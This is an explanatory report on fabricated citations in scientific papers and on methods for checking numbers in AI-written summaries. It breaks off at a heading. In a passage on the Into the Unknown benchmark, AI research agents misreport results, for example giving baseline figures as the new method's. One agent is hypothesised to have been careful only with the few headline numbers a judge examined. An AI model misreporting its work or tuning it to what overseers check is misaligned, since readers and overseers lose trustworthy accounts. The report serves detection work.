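A test of chatbots doesn't show how many invented references reach the literature, because researchers who ask a chatbot for references may check them, delete the bad ones or use only a few. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for invented ones. The papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where authors post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

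Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases of publications, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted a close match, so a spelling mistake didn't count as a fabrication. This left 4.9% of references unmatched. Many of these were websites, news articles and other non-academic sources, which GPT-4o-mini identified and removed, lowering the figure to 2.33%. Some titles had been garbled during extraction, and extracting them again lowered the figure to 1.54%.

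Finally, Zhao and colleagues looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear match, or if several papers had consistently cited a work with the same title.

Even then, an unmatched reference might be real, such as a chapter in an obscure book or a paper in a journal that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references rather than trying to identify individual ones. They measured the unmatched share before ChatGPT, when it was fairly stable, and treated only the later increase as hallucinated. If 1.0% of references had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025 (hypothetical figures), they would have counted 0.4% of the 2025 references as hallucinated.

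| Collection | References in the audit | Excess over baseline, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly estimates add up to 12,738. The data end in August, so Zhao and colleagues assumed the trends continued through December, which gave 146,932 for all of 2025.

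Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues examined only a random tenth of the papers. They must have scaled the result up, because 0.27% of the references in the sample would be about 800 a month.

They call the total conservative, with good reason. The audit checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and made-up authors passes. An invented reference that several papers have copied can also pass, because Google Scholar then shows several citations to it.

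The method assumes that the ordinary error rate has stayed the same since 2022. Databases have had less time to list obscure recent works that a 2025 paper might cite, and real references left unmatched for this reason would inflate the total. Zhao and colleagues ran several sensitivity tests and got consistent results, so this is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

The rise in unmatched references is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few full of fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is the pattern one would expect if authors accept a few AI suggestions without checking each one. Researchers who wrote the affected arXiv papers also had 62% fewer earlier publications than those who wrote similar papers, and may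 have known the literature less well.

### How Topaz and colleagues counted 4,046

In *Fabricated citations*, an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their co-authors (2026) tried to confirm each invented reference individually. They started with 2,471,758 papers and 125.6 million references from the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026.

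They kept only the 97.1 million references (77%) that included a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. For each reference, software fetched the PubMed record with that number, compared it with the reference as printed in the citing paper, and flagged the reference if the titles differed.

A mismatch usually has a harmless explanation, so the next steps removed false alarms. Software first discarded references that it had extracted badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then screened out mismatches caused by formatting differences, such as shortened titles. In one example from Topaz and colleagues, a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" corresponds to a real paper with a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities.

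They searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a title appeared in any of these, the reference was real but had the wrong number. They counted the rest as fabricated, a total of 4,046 references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

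About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. At the other extreme, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in a cancer journal cited 18 references that did not exist, out of the 30 that the team could check.

Review articles, which feed into clinical guidelines, were affected more often than other papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives fabrication rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers. These figures must refer to affected papers, because the audit found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 overall but 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Topaz in the Chinese press, gives the same two numbers as counts of fabricated references, which doesn't fit the totals. Because the rates count papers rather than references, part or all of the gap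 could come from reviews usually having longer reference lists, and so more chances to include a fake.

### Why the totals differ

The two audits disagree even about PubMed Central, so the three preprint archives that Zhao and colleagues included cannot fully explain the difference between 146,932 and 4,046. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025, about 20 times as high.

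The main reason is probably that the Topaz audit included only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference entered the audit only if a model, an author or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. Publishers' software often adds the identifier after finding the paper in PubMed, which it can't do for an invented paper. The 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues excluded were mostly to websites, books and reports, but they could easily include most of the invented papers. In the neurocritical care test, more than half of the references to non-existent papers had no identifier of any kind.

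The standard of proof also differs. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fake only after it had failed every check, and they didn't estimate how many fakes their filters let through. The Zhao total includes the whole unexplained increase, although no individual reference was identified as fake.

The totals also differ in scope, which widens the gap between them. One covers four collections and is scaled up from a sample, while the other counts only what the team found in open-access papers, though over more than three years instead of one.

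The smaller total is best read as a minimum, and the larger one is probably nearer the true scale. A third count also supports this. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, to examine a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one publication that didn't seem to exist.

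About 1.6% of the sampled publications contained an invalid reference, seven times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked about 3,900 of the publications by hand. If the 1.6% rate holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

### False alarms

Very few references are invented, so even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Software that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 97.1 million references in the Topaz audit would produce 9,710 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications the team reported. Topaz told 林 that this was the hardest technical problem in the project.

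To measure how well the filters worked, three reviewers judged 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them. The software's precision was 91%, meaning that about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. At that rate, around 360 of the 4,046 would be wrongly flagged.

These false alarms could even make the growth look smaller than it was. The number of fabricated references rose about 14-fold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. If the false alarms were spread evenly over all the papers, they would amount to 1.5 per 10,000, which is more than a third of the 2023 figure but a tiny part of the 2026 figure. Without them, the increase would be about 22-fold.

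Other checkers raise more false alarms. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in the *Nature* analysis, 22 had only genuine references and 13 remained unclear, so between 22% and 35% were false alarms. Formatting differences caused some of them. Bienz and colleagues deliberately built their tool to flag any reference that isn't a perfect match. A person typically has to check five to ten flagged references per paper, nearly all of them real.

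The Zhao method has no false-positive rate of this kind, because it doesn't label individual references. The baseline is supposed to account for the errors, which works for a total but doesn't help an editor decide whether to reject a manuscript.

### Causes other than AI

None of these audits observed anyone using a chatbot. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. The possible causes it lists are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Changes in which journals PubMed Central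 indexes may also have affected the rate of fabricated citations. These causes can overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot.

Some invented references are older than ChatGPT. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent education paper that many people would have blamed on AI, and found citations to it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when it finds the work in a reference list, even if it has never found the work itself. An author who searches for the title then sees an entry that seems to confirm that the work exists. So an author can copy a fake reference without using an LLM, although an LLM may have created it.

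In other cases, AI damages a reference to a real paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, discovered that a paper in a dental journal had cited a *Nature* article attributed to him that he had never written. The title resembled one of his preprints. One of the dental paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify references and that this one was "a corrupted citation". Publishers have also seen translation tools introduce such errors. Topaz himself used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but a journal editor caught one he had missed that the chatbot had made up.

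The evidence that AI is the main cause is circumstantial but fairly strong. The rate was stable for years and rose sharply after LLMs spread. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more such signs. Bienz and colleagues found no invented references in the 2021 proceedings they checked.

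The steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute this delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper takes to get published. Publication time can't fully explain it, because the rise on preprint servers, where papers appear without waiting for peer review, began at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI tools were by then starting to search the web and compile citations by themselves. If they are right, search hasn't removed the problem and may have led more people to let AI write their reference lists.

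### Conference papers and submissions

Computer science conferences have had some of the closest scrutiny, partly because their authors took up LLMs early. Bienz and colleagues used software without AI to check every paper from four high-performance computing conferences, then confirmed each case by hand. A larger study, described by Tay and by Naddaf and Quill, covered three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, screened two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.

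| Papers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| High-performance computing, 2021 proceedings | none |
| High-performance computing, 2025 proceedings | 38 references in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%) |
| Computational linguistics, 2024 | about 0.3% of papers |
| Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.6% of papers |
| NeurIPS, published papers | over 100 references |
| ICLR 2026, submissions | about 1,000 manuscripts flagged |

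Some of the 38 references had a reworded title but still led to a recognizable paper at the cited location, so not all of them were entirely invented. Bienz and colleagues also found 46 references in which most of the listed authors were wrong. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers mentioned using it for references. In one paper, a real reference ended in a web address with a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT, but the paper's disclosure mentioned using AI only for grammar.

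The ICLR figure isn't comparable with the others, because it covers submissions rather than accepted papers and not all the flags were confirmed. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check. In an earlier sample, which Bienz and colleagues cite, GPTZero found a hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions, or 20%. But 1,000 flagged manuscripts out of about 20,000 submissions is 5%, so a rate for ICLR is hard to interpret unless it's clear which count it comes from.

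Submissions generally contain more invented references than published papers do. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025, 2.2% of references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Screening evidently stops some of the fakes. Papers are rarely corrected after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

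### Real papers that do not contain the number

Suppose a summary says that a new drug cut hospital admissions by 40% and cites a heart failure trial. The paper exists, the authors and title are right, and the DOI works, so the reference would pass every audit described so far. But the paper reports a 22% lower hazard, and 40% appears nowhere in it. A wrong number may do more harm with a real reference than with a fake one, because a reader who checks that the paper exists will be reassured.

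The blog post *Just because an LLM said it doesn't mean it's true* describes a case in which Claude cited an industry report for the conclusion that the quality and durability of clothing had declined as companies moved to faster production and lower prices. The report does describe faster production and lower prices, but as far as the blogger could tell, it doesn't claim that quality or durability fell. Because the report supports half of Claude's sentence, someone who skims it for familiar phrases could easily conclude that it supports the whole sentence.

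Zhao and colleagues believe that unsupported claims with real references are more common than invented references, and harder to detect. Their audit can't test this because it doesn't compare claims with the text of the cited works. Human authors also make such mistakes. Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, but that figure may include wrong page numbers and misspelled names as well as misrepresented findings.

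Search reduces invented references more than it reduces references that don't support the claim. A chatbot that retrieves pages before answering, or a "deep research" tool that reads many pages and writes a long report, can link to documents it has found. But it still writes the sentences itself, and it can link a claim to a real page that doesn't support it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (February 2024) warned that LLMs widely used for medical assessments couldn't back up their claims with references. Davis and Mahmoud found signs of a trade-off in newer systems. Prompts with strict citation rules led to more bad references, while prompts without them led more often to unsupported claims.

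Das and colleagues tested legal question-answering systems that also worked from fetched documents, and even the one running GPT-5 made some unsupported claims. For numbers, the most likely fault is probably misattribution, as in the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced. Searching the cited paper for the digits wouldn't expose this fault.

In this kind of audit, the auditor has to split an answer into separate claims, open each cited source and decide whether it supports the claim as stated. Sources often can't be opened, and deciding whether they support a claim takes judgement. In a hypothetical audit of 100 numbers, each with a citation, five links are dead, ten lead to a paywall and 85 open. If 68 of those 85 sources contain the number with the right meaning, the tool scores 80% on the sources the auditor could read, but only 68% on all the citations. A company would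 probably advertise the 80%. The 68% is more useful to a reader without a journal subscription, who can't check the paywalled papers either.

Auditors also have to decide how to treat a real source that contains the number but took it from another paper. If a review article says the heart failure trial had 1,240 patients, a summary that cites the review has a source for the number. But if the review had miscopied it as 1,420, a summary that repeated that figure would match its source and still be wrong about the trial. A strict auditor would follow the citation to the trial's original paper, which takes longer and may lead to another paywall.

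## Tracing a number back to its source

The simplest automatic check on a number in a summary is to search the paper for it, which is called *value matching*. In the faulty summary of the heart failure trial, this would catch the 2.4-day reduction in hospital stays and the hazard ratio of 0.87 but miss the misattributed 620. Catching that error requires the number's *provenance*, a record of which sentence, table cell or file it came from.

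### Exact and approximate matches

Even a plain search needs rules for what counts as a match, because "1,240" and "1240" are the same number and "22%" is a fair rounding of 22.1%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents, accept a source value if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision. For example, a stored 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749, and a stored 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%.

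A looser rule accepts any number that is close enough. In *CHI*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) propose a Composite Hallucination Index for summaries, with separate scores for names, relations and quantities. The quantity score compares the numbers in an AI summary with those in the source and in a human-written reference summary. Two numbers match if they are identical apart from formatting, differ by no more than 5%, refer to the same date, or are linked by arithmetic, as when two quarterly revenues add up to a half-year figure. The software also records which noun each number belongs to, but uses this only to choose between several matching numbers, so a real number with the wrong label can still match.

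A 5% tolerance makes sense when a news summary turns 2,487,000 into "approximately 2.5 million", but in a clinical trial it can hide a change in the conclusion. The confidence interval in the heart failure trial runs from 0.62 to 0.97. If a summary gave the upper limit as 1.01, the software would accept it, because 1.01 is only 4.1% above 0.97. But the interval would then include 1, the value for no effect, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. The rounding rule would reject this error. It would also reject two others that the tolerance would accept: giving the heart failure trial's risk ratio, 0.81, as its hazard ratio, which is 0.78, and giving a p-value of 0.051 in another trial as 0.049.

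The formula for the quantity score has problems too. It combines five fractions, each between 0 and 1:

(e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂) ÷ (e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + e^*f*₃ + e^*f*₄ + e^*f*₅).

Here *f*₁ measures the overlap in numbers across all three texts, *f*₂ between the AI summary and the reference, and *f*₃ between the AI summary and the source. The term *f*₄ is the share of the summary's numbers found in neither of the other texts, and *f*₅ is meant to capture numbers that the summary leaves out. The score is 0.50 if all three texts contain exactly the same numbers, and 0.30 if the source and reference agree but the AI summary gets every number wrong. The score can never exceed 0.64, so the 0.95 that Katwe and colleagues give for a correct number in a worked example can't have come from this formula.

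The score's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may be partly because the raters gave most summaries top marks for consistency, which left little variation to predict.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

Value matching has a bigger weakness than loose tolerance, and the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues shows how big it is. Their data came from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The agents ran their own experiments and submitted their papers with all their files. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions and failed 114 of them on research integrity.

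The judge rarely recorded overt cheating, although people tend to describe such failures as fabrication. Only 1% of checks for hard-coded values failed, compared with 52% of checks that the paper matched the code and 38% of checks that numbers could be traced.

The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, they looked in the agent's files for a result with the same value and meaning.

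| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but for a different result | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting or an extraction error) | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The researchers deliberately sampled many numbers that their own checker had approved, so they reweighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, which lowered the misattributed share to 81%. Because of this oversampling, 53 out of 211 is also not an estimate of how often the agents' numbers were wrong.

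Some papers reported the baseline model's result as the new method's, or a single run's result as the average of three runs. Of the six numbers missing from the files, some came from earlier literature, and others seem to have been calculated during writing and never saved.

Value matching accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the first part of the sample and 87% in the second. The agents' files hold so many numbers that almost any value matches one of them. When the researchers made reported numbers wrong by adding seven to the last digit, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a number in the files.

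A research paper contains far fewer numbers than an agent's files, so accidental matches should be less common, but they can still happen often. Suppose a paper gives a hazard ratio and two confidence limits for each of 20 subgroups, and these 60 numbers are spread randomly between 0.50 and 1.49. That range contains only 100 two-decimal values, so an invented hazard ratio within it would match at least one of the 60 about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99^60 = 0.45).

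These agents were reporting their own experiments, so the split between misattributed and missing numbers may differ for summaries of other people's papers. An agent that has run dozens of similar experiments has many results to mix up, while a chatbot that has only the abstract may have no dropout rate to misattribute and may make one up. In the small test of Elicit and ChatGPT-4o, most of the incorrect answers included a fabricated value.

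AI agents that answer questions about company filings are a closer comparison, because they read documents other people wrote. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about US filings to agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They checked separately whether each number matched the digits in the filing and whether it referred to the right company, item, period and unit. Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of faulty claims had digits that matched the filing but referred to the wrong company, item, period or unit.

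One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, but it covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

The 68% to 82% range includes cases of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which isn't quite misattribution. Without them, the range is 54% to 72%. The questions also targeted confusing parts of the filings. For group totals, about 91% of claims had the right digits, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. For ordinary financial statements, Claude and GPT-6 Astra misattributed a real number in less than 2% of claims. Misattribution can therefore be the main type of error and still be rare if the source labels its numbers clearly.

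### A checker that compares contexts

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It doesn't use an AI model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The checker first extracts the claims by collecting every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores each number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

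Next, it extracts every number in the result files that the agent's programs wrote, and the label or line of text that identifies each one, to use as evidence. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it.

For each claim, the checker finds all the evidence with a matching value, leaving out bulk data such as very long lists. It then scores each match by how many words the two contexts share. If the claim's context has *c* different words, the two contexts have *s* words in common, and there are *u* different words in the two contexts combined, the score is

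*s* ÷ (√*u* × √*c*).

Suppose the claim's context has eight words and the evidence label has five. If they share three words, there are ten different words in total and the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √8) = 0.34. If they share only one, the score is 0.10, which is below the minimum of 0.12 needed to pass.

A wrong number can score well by chance if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the process with decoys, which are numbers slightly above and below the reported one. For 0.4583, it uses ten decoys between 0.4573 and 0.4593. The reported number passes only if it scores higher than every decoy.

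The checker then gives each number one of three verdicts. A number is *certified* if it passes both tests, *unattributed* if its value is in the files but it fails at least one test, and *untraced* if its value appears nowhere in the files except possibly in bulk data.

One agent's paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two numbers in the agent's files matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result for an encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the files, so matching by value alone would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just under the minimum, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human annotators agreed, labelling 0.8749 as traceable and 0.1000 as coming from the wrong source.

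### "Not verified" does not mean false

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of these were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the scoring rules before labelling any numbers, so they couldn't have adjusted the rules to fit the labels. Two of the researchers did the labelling. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

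However, the checker certified only 78 of the 158 traceable numbers in the sample, and about 35% after reweighting. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong for most of them.

The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases, something else in the files, often a line in a log, scored higher than the correct result. In 13, the correct result came first but scored slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words reduced the overlap. In the other six, decoys scored as high as the correct result, which can happen in a large grid of similar results. Sentences with several numbers would be a particular problem in summaries, which often put a sample size, an effect size and a confidence interval together.

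The researchers also tried an LLM as the verifier. Claude Opus 5.5 received the passage from the paper, the three best matches from the files, and the same instructions as the human annotators. The table shows the results for 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among accepted | Share of all traceable numbers found |
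|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both checker and Claude | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Claude and the checker were equally precise (89%), but Claude accepted many more numbers and so let through more errors. In the full sample, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. Claude also relied on the checker to find the three matches, so the result doesn't show how well it could trace numbers by itself.

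Using both makes sense. A number that both accept is very likely traceable. When only Claude accepts a number, Claude is right 80% of the time, so a person should check those numbers, starting with the ones that matter most.

The checker also reveals differences that a spot check can miss. Across 99 submissions, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from each of the others. The judge gave one of those others, opus-5.5, almost as high an integrity score as it gave the second OpenAI agent. But the checker certified only 14% of opus-5.5's numbers, although 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files. The judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper, and the agent may have been more careful with those than with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of that agent's numbers to test it.

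The judge's verdicts depended on the set-up. In a sample of 30 submissions, a second judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6.

### Making the model quote its source

Someone who summarizes a published paper usually doesn't have the authors' result files. But the software can require the model to copy the passage that contains each number, and a program can then search the paper for that passage. For the heart failure trial, the model might copy "hazard ratio for hospital admission 0.78 (95% CI 0.62 to 0.97)". If the summary gave the hazard ratio as 0.87, either the copied passage wouldn't contain that number or the program wouldn't find the passage in the paper.

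The search is necessary because models also get quotations wrong. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* compared Microsoft's Copilot with human researchers in analysing interviews and documents, and found that Copilot had altered or made up more than half of its quotations. Some newer tools do much better. *Interaction-finder* describes software that searches biomedical papers for links such as those between genes and diseases. The software found 98% of about 200,000 quotations in the source texts and discarded the rest.

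The program needs rules for what counts as a quotation. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a quotation must be one continuous passage, so that a model can't join separate fragments, and it must have at least two words and eight characters. The program ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. If a claim compares numbers, the model must quote each number and give the period it refers to.

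Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They built Skepthical, an AI system that looks for errors in scientific papers. Two models from different companies read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each statement, they copy at least eight consecutive words that include the number, and give the number exactly as printed. A program keeps only the statements for which both models supplied the same passage and number. A third model then receives the passage without the number that the others extracted, and identifies which number the statement is about. If its answer differs, the program drops the statement.

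Code then tests the arithmetic of the remaining statements. Another model looks for inconsistencies that the code can't test, such as a quantity that has different values in distant parts of the paper. It has to support each finding with a quotation, and the program discards any finding whose quotation isn't in the paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical by inserting errors into 30 recent papers, including 90 numerical errors. It found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers and 91% in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 working alone, with a long prompt based on the same instructions, found almost exactly the same shares. Skepthical's elaborate procedure therefore didn't find more numerical errors, though it does make the findings easier to check.

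Skepthical also raised fairly few false alarms. On the original papers, 2.8% of its flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly wrong, compared with 3.4% to 22.7% for single models with the long prompt. These figures cover all kinds of errors, and nobody tested the system without the quotation rule, so it isn't clear how much the rule contributed.

### Correct numbers with bad quotations

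Quotation checks can throw out correct numbers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, had two models extract 76 items, such as vibration limits, from Chinese test records. The models had to quote the records for every value, and a program deleted values whose quotations failed its checks. Almost all the remaining values were correct. But 53 of the 61 values it deleted were also correct, and the model had only shortened the quotation or left part of it out.

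As with the checker for research agents, a failed check is a reason to look at the source. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the model once more for important values with bad quotations, giving it only the relevant part of the records. They also stopped requiring a valid quotation when a second model had extracted the same value.

Sometimes the number is right but the quotation given to support it is defective. Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *TASCopilot*, had a small Gemma model extract facts from 33 papers on neutron scattering, a technique for studying materials. Two of the authors reviewed 268 facts that the model had marked as supported. They found 186 correct facts with sound quotations and another 27 with the right value but a defective quotation, for example one stitched together from separate fragments. The other 55 had different faults, such as a value in the wrong field.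 The reviewers started with facts that the software had flagged as suspicious, so the model's overall record was probably better.

### Real quotations for wrong claims

A quotation can be real and contain the right digits without supporting the claim. In the satellite records, one model gave 65 g as the vibration level at which a test must stop. But the sentence it quoted gave 65 g as a limit on how strongly the satellite part could respond. The program detected the error only after Wu and colleagues added a rule that a quotation for a stopping level must mention stopping.

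For the heart failure trial, a model could support "a trial of 620 patients" with the sentence "620 patients were assigned to the drug and 620 to placebo". The program would find both the sentence and the number. A person reading the quotation would see the mistake without having to search a twenty-page paper. The table shows how this kind of check would handle the faulty summary from the first section.

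| Fault | Value matching | Program finds the quotation | Person reads the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays 2.4 days shorter | caught | caught | caught |
| Hazard ratio 0.87 | caught | caught | caught |
| "620 patients" | missed | missed | caught |
| No confidence interval | missed | missed | may be noticed |
| Conclusion too broad | missed | missed | may be noticed |

How often a real quotation fails to support the claim depends on the task. *Interaction-finder* reports a manual check of one extraction from each of 60 topics, in which the passage supported the claimed link in 54. An entailment model or an LLM judge can automate this check, but those make mistakes too.

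Checking quotations is also a poor way to find omissions. When Wu and colleagues deliberately removed one of the three test directions from the extracted data, the remaining quotations were all real and passed the check. Only a comparison with the second model's output revealed the omission.

Asking a model which sentences it used is not very reliable either. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three older models, including GPT-4o, to list the sentences behind an answer. They then repeated the question with only those sentences as the source. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

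Their own system, BLIP, uses trial and error to find a small part of the document that still produces the same answer, then removes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. This costs about as much as asking the original question. The remaining passage reproduces the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If a model mistook the 620 patients in one group for the whole trial, BLIP would probably return the sentence about the group sizes, which is the one a human checker needs.

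Another option is to let the model select text but not write any. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers only with exact passages from them, and prompts the model to return nothing if a paper contains no answer. A program can then check the passages and rule out changed digits. But the result is a set of extracts, so a reader who wants a short summary in plain language still needs a person or a model to write it.

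### Where PDFs and tables get in the way

Most of these checks work best when every number has a clear label in clean text. But a paper's most important numbers are often in tables, where there may be no sentence to quote. A model required to quote eight consecutive words for a cell containing "0.78" may write a sentence of its own. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a review of 17 sources that found one recorded quotation that appeared nowhere in its source, because the sentence had been composed from a table cell.

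For a number from a table, it is better to record its cell, identified by row label, column heading and caption. Wu and colleagues tested this on short AI-written summaries of a results table. They put 30 errors in each summary by swapping numbers between cells. A program that compared each number with its own cell caught all of them. Value matching, which only checks that a number appears somewhere in the table, missed them because every swapped number did.

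That table, however, came directly from the researchers' software, so its rows and columns were intact. When a PDF table collapses into a single line, an exact quotation such as "Switched treatment 41" doesn't show which group the 41 patients were in. If the software rebuilds the table with a column out of place, checking the cell will confirm a wrong number, because the summary and the evidence come from the same faulty text. The program or the reader has to go back to the image of the page.

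Formatting can also keep real quotations from matching their source. A PDF may split words at the end of a line, and *The Lancet* prints its decimal points at mid-height (0·78). *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits with 5.4 million quotations, of which 90.1% matched the source text exactly. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently, or because the quotation came from text in another part of the database. In the satellite study, changing the table separators, date formats and headings in the records caused the program to delete 20 correct items from one model's output.

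The usual remedy is to ignore punctuation. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* checks each quotation first against the text almost as it stands, then again after removing everything except letters and digits. The difference between the two results shows how many failures come only from formatting. This works for words but can hide errors in numbers, because 1.57 and 15.7 both become 157 and minus signs disappear. A checker for summaries should be lenient about the words in a quotation and strict about the digits, decimal points and signs.

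The checker for research agents skips whole numbers, because most of those in a paper are counts, years or labels. In a medical summary, that would leave the sample size and the number of patients admitted to hospital unchecked. A version for summaries would have to check whole numbers too and accept more accidental matches.

Correct numbers, such as the 22.1% of the drug group admitted to hospital, may also be missing from the paper because the model calculated them. But if a checker accepts any number it can calculate from those in the paper, many invented numbers would pass. A paper with 40 different numbers has 780 pairs. Dividing the smaller number in each pair by the larger gives 780 percentages, and there are only 999 possible values from 0.1% to 99.9% to one decimal place. The model should therefore state the calculation and quote each input, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve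 LLM Fact-Checking?* requires for comparisons. A reader can then see whether the model divided by the right total.

If a number appears only as a bar or a point in a chart, there is no text to quote. The summary can cite the chart and mark the number as an estimate, so a reader knows where to look and doesn't expect an exact match.

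## Checking numbers with AI judges, arithmetic and human readers

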